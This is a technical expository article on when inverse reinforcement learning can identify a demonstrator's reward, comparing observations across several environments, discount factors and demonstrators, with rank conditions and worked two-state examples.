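# Identifying rewards from behavior across several environments, discount factors and demonstrators

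## Why one observed policy does not determine the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The learner, a person or a program, watches the agent make a series of choices, assumes it chooses well or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that would explain those choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds good behavior. Economists study the same inverse problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how closely the mathematics of the two fields agrees.

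The question goes back at least to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether the behavior of an optimal controller reveals the costs it minimizes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its present form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by describing all the rewards under which a given behavior is optimal. There are many such rewards, so one observed policy does not determine which is the true one. One remedy is to observe behavior under the same reward with several transition laws, discount factors, deadlines or tasks, or from several agents. Understanding why this helps requires knowing exactly how much a single agent in a single setting leaves undetermined.

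A learner can use any reward that fits the observed behavior if it only needs to copy a driver on the roads where the driver was filmed, but not if it needs to predict behavior under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict what people would do under lower ones. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on which reward is chosen from those that fit the old behavior equally well.

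### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in one of finitely many states s and picks one of finitely many actions a. The transition law T(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s'. The states, actions and transition law together make up the environment. The reward r(s,a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, so an agent with γ = 0 considers only the current reward.

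A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total reward that an agent obtains from state s onward. The demonstrator is the agent whose behavior the learner observes. In the simplest version of IRL, the learner knows the environment, the discount factor and the demonstrator's entire policy, and only the reward r is unknown.

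The problem appears even in a world with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always succeed. Staying in state 1 earns a reward of 1, and every other choice earns 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

### Inequalities from strict optimizers, equations from soft ones

A strictly optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest long-run total. In the small world it stays in state 1 forever, and from state 2 it moves to state 1. The learner can conclude only that the chosen action is at least as good as the other one in each state. Staying in state 1 forever is worth 2r(1,stay), since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and a little algebra turns the two comparisons into

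1.5 r(1,stay) ≥ r(1,move) + 0.5 r(2,move)

r(1,stay) + r(2,move) ≥ 2 r(2,stay)

These are two inequalities on four unknown numbers. The true reward satisfies them, but so do the true reward multiplied by a million and a reward that subtracts 0.9 for each move. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because it makes every policy optimal.

The general form is a theorem of Ng and Russell, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate for rewards that depend only on the state. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, P_π for the same matrix under the policy, and R for the list of state rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if

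(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inverse matrix adds up discounted rewards along the policy's future, and the difference in front of it compares where the chosen action leads with where action a would have led. Every solution set of this kind is a region with flat sides that contains R = 0.

A soft-optimal demonstrator gives the learner much more. Such an agent maximizes reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures randomness: it is zero when the agent always does the same thing and highest when all actions are equally likely. The resulting policy gives every action a positive probability, and better actions get more of it:

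π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'),

where the first sum runs over all actions b and the second over all next states s'. Here V includes the entropy bonus. As λ shrinks toward zero the agent becomes a strict optimizer, and as λ grows its choices flatten out.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates why someone might care about entropy with a traveler who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because one mistake would ruin the faster plan. Economists reach the same formula without assuming any taste for randomness. Their agents optimize strictly, but the payoff of each action includes a small private shock that the observer cannot see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with matching scales, the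 two models produce the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behavior, so no amount of this data can distinguish them.

Taking logarithms of the policy gives one equation for each state and action:

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

The left side is observable because a soft optimizer eventually tries every action. If the agent can also get from any state to any other, a learner with a long enough record can estimate both the policy and the transition law by counting, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With λ = 1, the soft-optimal demonstrator in the small world stays with probability 0.794 in state 1 and 0.414 in state 2. The learner now has exact probabilities, whereas the strict optimizer gave only a ranking.

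### One reward for every value function

The equations still contain two unknown functions, r and V. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues settles what follows. Fix a policy that gives every action positive probability, an environment, a discount factor and λ. Then for any function v on the states, chosen freely, there is exactly one reward with that soft-optimal policy and with v as its value function:

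r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

There can be at most one such reward, because the formula is the logarithmic equation solved for r. The work lies in showing that v really is the value function of the reward so built. Let g(s) be the gap between the true value function and v, divided by λ. Substitution gives

exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ T(s'|s,a) g(s')).

The right side is an average, so it cannot exceed exp(γ max g). At the state where g is largest, this means max g ≤ γ max g, and since γ is below 1, max g cannot be positive. The same argument at the state where g is smallest shows that min g cannot be negative, so the gap g is zero everywhere.

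Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| unknown entries. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves one free number for each state, the value v(s). A learner who must also infer the discount factor and the demonstrator's beliefs about the transition law has even more unknowns to determine from the same policy.

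Two rewards therefore produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') for some function Φ on the states. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice. Φ is called a potential, and adding such a term to a reward is called potential-based shaping. The set of all such terms is the ambiguity space of the environment and discount factor.

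Suppose we add Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions sum to Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …, and everything cancels except Φ(s₀). Every path from a given state gains the same amount, so the agent's choices don't change.

### What goes wrong in the two-state world

The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives the reward log π when λ = 1. The table compares this reward with the true reward and a third reward from the same family. All three produce identical behavior at γ = 0.5. The last column gives the prediction under each reward for a demonstrator in the same world with γ = 0.

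| Reward | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 | Probability of staying in states 1 and 2, γ = 0.5 | The same, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.794, 0.414 | 0.731, 0.500 |
| log π | −0.231 | −1.579 | −0.882 | −0.534 | 0.794, 0.414 | 0.794, 0.414 |
| Staying fixed at 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.794, 0.414 | 0.881, 0.269 |

The original demonstrator tends to leave state 2 because state 1 gives a reward later. The reward log π includes the value of that later reward in the immediate reward for leaving. An agent with the same true reward but γ = 0 ignores later rewards and is indifferent in state 2, but a learner who trusts log π predicts that it will still tend to leave. The reward log π only restates the observed behavior. A demonstrator who had this reward would act the same way under any discount factor and any transition law, because its value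 function would be zero everywhere.

Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator, but common methods use something close to it. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum-entropy IRL methods give each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its summed rewards. This implicitly assumes that the value function is constant, and therefore that the demonstrator is myopic.

Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity left by a soft-optimal demonstrator is harmless if the learner uses the inferred reward in the same environment and with the same discount factor, because all the rewards that fit the behavior rank every policy in the same order. (This isn't true for a strictly optimal demonstrator. Except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always rewards that share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.) Any change to the transition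 law or the discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee for soft-optimal demonstrators. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, designed to track the worst-case loss from optimizing the wrong reward. Under the new conditions, rewards that fit the old behavior can be the maximum distance of 1 apart. The only exception for the discount factor is an environment in which the agent's actions don't affect the next state.

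Suppose the learner has the true reward plus a shaping term built with the old discount factor γ₁, and uses it with a new one, γ₂. The part of the shaping term that does not affect the policy under γ₂ drops out, leaving (γ₂ − γ₁) Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s'). This remainder can be large even when the discount factors are nearly equal, because the data do not limit the size of Φ.

### Adding assumptions instead of observations

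The third reward in the table comes from the standard fix in economics, which is to supply the |S| missing numbers by specifying the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Kang explains that in Rust's study of bus-engine replacement, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification. In the two-state world, a learner who knows that moving earns nothing recovers the true reward exactly, but one who assumes that staying earns nothing gets the third row, with a reward of −2 for leaving state 1 and 1 for leaving state 2.

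Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that any observed policy is compatible with any anchor. But the wrong anchor leads to a predicted probability of 0.269 that the agent with γ = 0 stays in state 2, when the true probability is 0.5. Rawat and Rust's warning therefore matters more for a learner who wants predictions in new conditions.

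Another option is to restrict what the reward may depend on. Amin and Singh, like Ng and Russell, study state-only rewards r(s), which depend on where the agent is but not on what it does there. Cao and colleagues mostly study state-action rewards r(s,a). Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state as well.

Within one environment the last form adds nothing, because averaging over next states gives an ordinary r(s,a). That average changes with the transition law, so the forms are no longer equivalent once environments vary. A potential-based shaping term defined on the next state itself leaves optimal behavior unchanged under every transition law, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Results about one form of reward therefore do not automatically apply to another.

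A reward that depends only on the state has |S| unknowns, and one policy can be enough to find them. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy then determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the only functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action are the constants. The two-state world meets this condition. If being in state 1 earned 1 and being in state 2 earned 0, the demonstrator would stay with probability 0.622 in state 1 and 0.378 in state 2, and the learner could calculate the reward difference of 1 from those probabilities.

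The observed policy can also show that the reward is not state-only. Under any state-only reward, the log-odds of staying in the two states must be equal and opposite, because the agent compares the same two futures in both states. The observed probabilities of 0.794 and 0.414 give log-odds of 1.349 and −0.348, so no state-only reward fits them. In richer environments, the same check works whenever there are more observed numbers than unknowns, but passing it does not prove that the reward is independent of the agent's actions.

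### What counts as success

Observing behavior cannot remove all ambiguity about the reward. Adding the same number c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) and does not affect any choice. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with known λ, success therefore means identifying the reward up to a constant, so that any two rewards that fit the data differ only by the same number added everywhere.

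Doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged, so a learner who does not know λ, the demonstrator's noise level, cannot learn the scale of the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of route and activity choice, lists this trade-off among the limits of behavioral identification. The review also notes that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts. Otherwise, a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

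A strictly optimal demonstrator has no λ to set the reward's units, so the reward can be identified at best up to a positive scale and an additive constant. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that state-only rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a positively rescaled and shifted copy of the other. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent because subtracting 1 from each entry of the first and dividing by 3 gives the second. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability. It never affects predictions of optimal behavior, since equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in all these environments.

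They put the all-zero reward in the same category, because it fits any record of strictly optimal behavior, however long. Their definition of success makes an exception for agents that truly have no preferences. By contrast, a soft optimizer would choose all actions equally often under a constant reward, so any departure from equal frequencies rules that reward out.

They call the remaining cases experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards fit the behavior seen so far but would produce different behavior elsewhere. Their example is an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The only reward might be at x, or there might also be a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. The observed policy is the same in both cases. If the walls are rebuilt so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at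 most 4, an agent that heads for y reveals that y has a reward and roughly how large it is compared with the reward at x.

Except for the constant, the free numbers in Theorem 1 are removable in this sense. The three rewards in the table produce the same policy at γ = 0.5 but different policies at γ = 0, so a second demonstrator with the same reward and a different discount factor would be enough to distinguish them.

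## What two demonstrators in different environments reveal

Suppose a learner watches two soft-optimal demonstrators who share a reward but act under different transition laws. Each policy alone leaves one free number in the reward for every state. But the same reward has to explain both policies, and most changes to it that preserve the first policy would alter the second. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single agent who adapts to a changing environment provides the same evidence, which suits economics and finance, where conditions rarely stay the same.

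### Two ambiguity spaces and what they share

For a function v of the state, Tᵢv denotes the expected value of v in the next state, for each state and action, under the transition law of environment i. The ambiguity space Uᵢ consists of all shaping terms v − γᵢTᵢv. It has dimension |S|, because the shaping term for any single action determines v.

The first policy identifies the reward up to an element of U₁, and the second identifies it up to an element of U₂. Together they identify it up to an element of the intersection of U₁ and U₂, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) state in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The intersection always contains the constants, so two demonstrators can at best identify the reward up to a constant.

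A new transition law helps because it can change the directions in reward space that behavior reveals. A policy's occupancy measure lists the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state and action, and the policy's average reward is the sum of rewards weighted by these shares. All the occupancy measures possible in one environment lie in a flat set perpendicular to that environment's ambiguity space. Behavior there reveals the reward only along directions in which the available policies' occupancy measures differ, and a new transition law tilts the flat set. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) add together the directions that each environment reveals. The directions that remain hidden are those that lie in every ambiguity space.

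Identifying the reward up to a constant matters for predicting behavior in new environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rewards that fit the data agree on optimal behavior under every transition law in a neighborhood of the original one, however small, exactly when they differ only by constants. The proof finds two transition laws in any such neighborhood that together rule out every other difference. A learner can sometimes predict behavior in one particular new environment without identifying the reward this precisely.

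### From value-distinguishing pairs to a rank test

Cao and colleagues call two environments, with their discount factors, value-distinguishing if the equation

w₁ − γ₁T₁w₁ = w₂ − γ₂T₂w₂ in every state and for every action

has no solutions except those in which w₁ or w₂ is constant. If one of them is constant, so is the other: for w₁ = c the left side equals c(1 − γ₁), and only w₂ = c(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂) gives the same on the right. The definition therefore says that the two ambiguity spaces share only the constants.

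Their Theorem 2 states that for a value-distinguishing pair, the reward that explains both policies either does not exist or is unique up to a constant. The proof starts from the formula that expresses a reward through a policy and its value function. Applied to each demonstrator, it gives two expressions for the same reward. Setting them equal yields

(v₁ − γ₁T₁v₁) − (v₂ − γ₂T₂v₂) = λ log(π₂/π₁).

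The learner knows everything in this equation except v₁ and v₂, which leaves |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a solution of the same system with zero on the right side, and here the only such solutions are constants. So if a solution exists, the data determine v₁ up to a constant, and the formula then gives the reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues give a calculation that replaces a direct check of the definition, which would mean searching through all pairs of functions. Let I be the identity matrix and T₁(a) the matrix of transition probabilities under action a in environment 1. For each action, they put I − γ₁T₁(a) beside I − γ₂T₂(a), then stack the results for all actions into a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent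 columns, is 2|S| − 1.

The rank is always less than 2|S|, because the columns sum to zero when each of the first |S| is weighted by 1/(1 − γ₁) and each of the rest by −1/(1 − γ₂). This weighting corresponds to adding a constant to the reward. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, only multiples of this weighting give zero, so the rewards in any two solutions can differ only by a constant.

At any lower rank, some non-constant w₁ has the same shaping term in environment 1 as some w₂ has in environment 2. This term varies across states, because it is at least (1 − γ₁) max w₁ where w₁ is largest and at most (1 − γ₁) min w₁ where w₁ is smallest. Adding it to the true reward gives a different reward that produces both policies, so no inference method could tell the two rewards apart. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. When it fails, 2|S| minus the rank is the dimension of the space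 of shaping terms common to both environments.

### A world in which "stay" sometimes slips

Return to the two-state world with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, where staying in state 1 earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Add a second environment in which "move" still always succeeds but "stay" carries the agent to the other state with probability q. The stacked matrix is:

| State and action | Original, state 1 | Original, state 2 | Slipping, state 1 | Slipping, state 2 |
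|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5q | −0.5q |
| 1, move | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5q | 0.5 + 0.5q |
| 2, move | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

At q = 0 the last two columns repeat the first two and the rank is 2, so the second demonstrator adds no information about the reward. For any q above 0 the rank is 3, which is 2|S| − 1, so the two policies identify the reward up to a constant.

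The ambiguity spaces show why. The two "move" rows are the same in both environments and force w₁ = w₂. The "stay" rows then require 0.5q times the difference between their shared function's values in the two states to be zero, so the function is constant if q is positive.

The slip makes staying in state 1 a little less attractive, because the agent may lose its place there. It makes staying in state 2 more attractive, because the agent may land in state 1 without choosing to move. The soft-optimal policies are:

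| Slip probability q | Probability of staying in state 1 | Probability of staying in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7939 | 0.4138 |
| 0.01 | 0.7929 | 0.4152 |
| 0.5 | 0.7558 | 0.4676 |

For q = 0.5, the learner can recover the reward by hand. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which state 1 is worth more than state 2 in the original and the slipping environment. The two equations for "move" give D₁ − D₂ = 0.177. The log-odds of staying in state 1 fall from 1.348 to 1.130, and twice this drop gives D₁ − (1 − q)D₂ = 0.437. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives qD₂ = 0.260, so D₂ = 0.520 and D₁ = 0.697. Putting D₁ into the formula for the reward gives 1 for staying in state 1 and 0 for everything else, with the same constant added to each.

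The same steps work for q = 0.01, but qD₂ is then only 0.0069. The learner must divide it by 0.01, so small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward. The rank test gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't measure this sensitivity to error.

The calculation also shows how much the environments must differ. Suppose two environments share a discount factor and at least one action has the same effects in both, as "move" does here. That action forces w₁ = w₂, and each state and action whose outcome differs between the environments then gives one equation on the function. The learner needs |S| − 1 independent equations. In the two-state world one is enough, so the reward would be identifiable even if "stay" slipped only in state 1. In a grid of 100 squares, at least 99 combinations of state and action must have different outcomes. Villin and colleagues write that as few as two "sufficiently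 different" environments resolve the ambiguity, but when there are many states, those two environments must differ in many places.

### Three or more demonstrators

A third demonstrator adds a third block of |S| columns and another |S||A| rows, which compare it with the first. Rolland and colleagues prove that three policies identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the enlarged matrix has rank 3|S| − 1. They give a recursive construction for any number of demonstrators, and by the same argument about zero weightings, the required rank for n demonstrators is n|S| − 1. The shortfall in rank again measures the intersection of the ambiguity spaces, now for all n demonstrators. Each further demonstrator either shrinks this intersection or leaves it unchanged.

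Three demonstrators together can identify a reward when no two of them can. For example, suppose an environment has three states, where "move" goes to the next state in a cycle and "stay" keeps the agent where it is. In a second environment, choosing "stay" in state 1 sometimes leads to state 2. In a third, it leads to state 3 with the same probability. The discount factor is the same in all three.

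Comparing the first and second environments forces the undetermined function to take equal values in states 1 and 2 but leaves its value in state 3 free. The first and third force equal values in states 1 and 3, and the second and third force equal values in states 2 and 3. Each pair leaves one free number besides the constant, while all three environments together leave only the constant. But when the state includes an exogenous variable such as the weather, no number of demonstrators is enough to leave only the constant.

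### When no common reward fits

A single soft-optimal demonstrator can never contradict the model, because some reward always fits its policy, but two demonstrators can. When the rank is 2|S| − 1, the |S||A| equations include |S||A| − 2|S| + 1 more than the learner needs to find the unknowns, and policies that do not come from a common reward will usually violate some of the equations. There are 31 extra equations with ten states and five actions, but only one with two actions, regardless of the number of states.

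In the two-state world the check is simple. Add the log-odds of staying in state 1 to the log-odds of staying in state 2. The extra value of state 1 raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels and leaves

r(1,stay) − r(1,move) + r(2,stay) − r(2,move).

This sum equals 1 for the true reward, whatever the slip probability, and all the policies in the table give this value. If the second demonstrator instead stayed with probability 0.8 in both states, the sum would be 2.77, so no reward could explain both agents.

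Failing the check shows that some assumption is wrong, but not which one. The agents may have different rewards, or the second may be noisier. With λ = 2, its sum would be 0.5 even if it had the same reward as the first.

A solution to the equations does not prove that the two demonstrators share a reward. Suppose the second demonstrator, in the environment with q = 0.5, earns 1 for staying in state 2 instead of state 1. Its sum is also 1, so the equations have a solution. The learner infers rewards of 5 for staying in state 1, 6 for leaving it, 2 for staying in state 2 and 0 for leaving it, up to an added constant. This reward reproduces both policies exactly, but it is not the true reward of either demonstrator.

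Cao and colleagues find the same pattern in a continuous problem, where the state is a single number that evolves linearly with Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic in the state and the action. One policy restricts the reward's three quadratic coefficients to a line in three-dimensional space and, once these are known, its two linear coefficients to a line in a plane. A second policy, for a different transition law or discount factor, gives another line in the space and another in the plane. If the two lines in the space are not parallel, and neither are the two in the plane, each pair meets in at most one point, so any quadratic reward that fits both policies is unique up to a constant. Two lines in three-dimensional space usually don't meet, in which case no quadratic reward fits both policies.

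### What the theorems take as given

The theorems assume that the demonstrators share one reward and that the learner knows both transition laws, both discount factors, λ and the exact policies. In practice the learner estimates the policies from finite records, so the equations hold only approximately.

The consistency check can miss a mistake about the transition law. If "stay" slips with probability 0.5 but the learner assumes 0.25, the sum of log-odds is still 1 in both environments, and the learner infers rewards of 1.52, 0.78, 0.26 and 0 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves for the one-environment problem that, under nearly all standard models of behavior, a wrong transition law or discount factor can lead to an inferred reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward.

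If both demonstrators share an unknown λ, the learner loses only the scale of the reward, as before. Villin and colleagues also assume a known noise level. They show that their method's guarantees still hold if the assumed level is wrong, but with an additional error that grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the assumed model.

"The same reward" means that each state and action has the same reward in both environments, so the reward can't depend on where the agent ends up. If the agent received a reward of 1 for finishing a step in state 1, then choosing "stay" there would give an average reward of 1 in the original environment but only 0.5 in the one where "stay" fails half the time.

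The demonstrators must also reach every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the one-environment result beyond finite state and action spaces. In this setting, the ambiguity consists of shaping terms and arbitrary changes to the reward in situations that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero. The reward in a state that no demonstrator can enter stays undetermined even if the stacked matrix has the required rank.

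Identifying the reward also requires that no hidden constraints limit the demonstrators' choices. In an example from the 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent with λ = 1 chooses between actions worth 0 and 2, but a safety rule caps the probability of the better action at 3/4, so the agent picks it exactly 3/4 of the time. A learner who overlooks the rule infers a reward difference of 1.10, while one who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10.

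The entropy bonus is less essential, since Rolland and colleagues replace it with other strongly convex penalties on the policy that still make the optimal policy unique. This changes only the λ log π term in the equations. The rank condition stays the same because it involves only the transition laws and discount factors. Rolland and colleagues exclude agents who always take the best action, or do so except for occasional random choices, because such policies yield only inequalities.

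Strong convexity alone is not enough, however. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample with one state and two actions whose rewards are 0 and 2. Under the entropy bonus, the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88, from which the learner can recover the reward difference of 2. Under a penalty of half the sum of squared probabilities, which is strongly convex, the agent always chooses the better action, and would do so for any difference of 1 or more. The learner therefore gets only an inequality, as with a strict optimizer.

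The guarantee requires a penalty whose slope becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero. Entropy has this property, but the squared penalty and sparse Tsallis entropy, a variant designed to let agents give poor actions zero probability, do not. The equations still hold for those two penalties if the observed policies give every action positive probability.

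## What two demonstrators with different discount factors reveal

A learner can identify a reward shared by two demonstrators even in the same environment, as long as one discounts the future more heavily than the other. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of intensive care units, where physicians differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. They interpret a more aggressive practice as a smaller discount factor because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's state. If the physicians share a goal and differ only in how much they discount the future, a learner can use the differences in their decisions to separate immediate reward from expected future reward.

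### How patience changes a choice

For a soft-optimal demonstrator in state s, λ times the log-odds of choosing action a over action b is

r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)] V(s').

The difference in rewards is the agent's immediate gain from choosing a. The sum is its later gain, through the states that a makes more likely. The learner can recover only their total from one policy. A demonstrator with the same reward and a different discount factor has the same immediate gain but usually a different later one. The value function V also changes with γ, so the learner has to solve for two value functions, just as it does when the transition laws differ.

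The simplest case is a demonstrator with γ = 0. The later gain disappears, so the log-odds between two actions in a state are exactly the difference in their rewards. But we can't learn from this demonstrator's choices which states are better to be in, because adding 5 to every reward in one state would not change those choices. A more patient demonstrator gives up immediate reward to reach better states, so its choices let us compare states.

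### The two-state example completed

In the two-state world, staying in state 1 earns 1 and everything else earns 0. With λ = 1, the two demonstrators behave as follows.

| Discount factor | Probability of staying in state 1 | Probability of staying in state 2 | Log-odds of staying in state 1 | Log-odds of staying in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.414 | 1.348 | −0.348 |

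The first row gives the reward differences within each state. Staying earns 1 more than moving in state 1 and the same as moving in state 2. Let D be how much more state 1 is worth than state 2 to the demonstrator with γ = 0.5. Staying in state 1 keeps the agent in the better state, so 1.348 = 1 + 0.5D. Staying in state 2 keeps it in the worse one, so −0.348 = 0 − 0.5D. Both equations give D = 0.697. If the two values of D had differed, no common reward could have explained both demonstrators.

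The learner can now set the value of state 2 to 0 and that of state 1 to 0.697, and put them into the formula for the reward, log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.5v(s'):

- staying in state 1: −0.231 + 0.697 − 0.348 = 0.118
- moving from state 1: −1.579 + 0.697 − 0 = −0.882
- staying in state 2: −0.882 + 0 − 0 = −0.882
- moving from state 2: −0.534 + 0 − 0.348 = −0.882

Staying in state 1 earns exactly 1 more than anything else, so this reward is the true reward with 0.882 subtracted everywhere. A different starting value for state 2 would change only the number subtracted.

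### When two discount factors are enough

Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. Rolland and colleagues prove that two policies from one environment, with known and different discount factors, identify the reward up to a constant if and only if vertically stacking the differences T_a − T_b between actions gives a matrix of rank |S| − 1.

To see why, consider a change to the reward that preserves both policies. It must be a shaping term for both discount factors, so there are functions w₁ and w₂ with w₁ − γ₁T_a w₁ = w₂ − γ₂T_a w₂ for every action a. Both sides contain the same matrix, so the equation rearranges to

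w₁ − w₂ = T_a(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) for every action a.

The left side does not depend on the action, so from each state the function u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ has the same expected next value under every action. This means (T_a − T_b)u = 0 for every pair of actions. Constants always satisfy this, because each row of a transition matrix sums to 1. If the rank is |S| − 1, only constants do, so u equals some constant c. Then w₁ − w₂ = c as well, and solving the two equations gives w₁ = c(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂). Since w₁ is constant, the reward changes by the same amount everywhere.

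If the rank is lower, there is a non-constant function u whose expected next value, h, is the same for all actions. In that case

w₁ = (u − γ₂h)/(γ₁ − γ₂) and w₂ = (u − γ₁h)/(γ₁ − γ₂)

solve the equation, since w₁ − w₂ = h and γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ = u. They cannot both be constant, because u would then be constant too. Their common shaping term changes the reward without changing either policy.

In the two-state world, T_stay − T_move has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required. The 100-square grid with noisy moves in Rolland and colleagues' experiments also meets this requirement.

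The condition does not involve the discount factors, so if one pair of different values is enough, every other such pair is too. But the formulas divide by γ₁ − γ₂, so close values amplify errors in the policies, just as a small slip probability does. If the less patient demonstrator in the two-state world had γ = 0.49 instead of 0, it would stay in state 1 with probability 0.7926, compared with 0.7939 for the more patient one.

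Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition under which one policy identifies a state-only reward. A learner who assumes a state-only reward assumes that all actions in a state earn the same reward, while a demonstrator with γ = 0 lets the learner observe how rewards differ between actions. In both cases, only a single value function remains unknown, and behavior depends on it only through differences in where the actions lead.

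Further discount factors can help when two are not enough. Suppose an agent's action affects the next state only in state 1, where one action leads to state 2 and the other to state 3. State 2 always leads to state 4, and states 3 and 4 always lead back to state 1. In states 2, 3 and 4, every demonstrator's log-odds equal the reward difference between the actions, so each new demonstrator adds only one new number, its log-odds in state 1. The learner still needs four numbers: the reward difference between the actions in state 1, and three differences between the rewards of different states. It needs at least four discount factors to find them, and four are enough.

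However, a third discount factor adds nothing if the transition matrix of at least one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking that action before or after any other does not change where the agent is likely to end up. Rolland and colleagues prove that, in that case, any reward that fits two demonstrators with different positive discount factors also gives the right behavior for every other positive discount factor, even if the reward is not identified.

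### Quadratic rewards

In the continuous problem of Cao and colleagues, the next state is μ₀ + μ_s s + μ_a a plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation may change with the state s and the action a at rates σ_s and σ_a. Each policy confines the reward's three quadratic coefficients to a line in three-dimensional space and its two linear coefficients to a line in a plane. Policies for two discount factors are almost always enough to determine all five coefficients.

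A soft-optimal agent in this problem draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state and whose variance is fixed. Its policy therefore consists of three numbers, while the reward has five unknown coefficients besides the constant. The two missing numbers are the slope and the curvature of the value function. The unknown curvature produces the line in space, and the unknown slope produces the line in the plane. Their directions are

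(γ(μ_s² + σ_s²) − 1, 2γ(μ_sμ_a + σ_sσ_a), γ(μ_a² + σ_a²)) in space, and

(γμ_s − 1, γμ_a) in the plane.

Cao and colleagues print a plus sign before the 1 in the plane's direction, but their derivation gives a minus. By their Theorem 7, two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if neither pair of lines is parallel, and a corollary adds that two different discount factors always meet this condition. The discount factor multiplies every term in the direction except the −1, so changing it rescales the other terms and turns the line. But the action must affect the average next state. If μ_a is 0, the second coordinate of the plane's direction is 0 for every discount factor, and the lines stay parallel.

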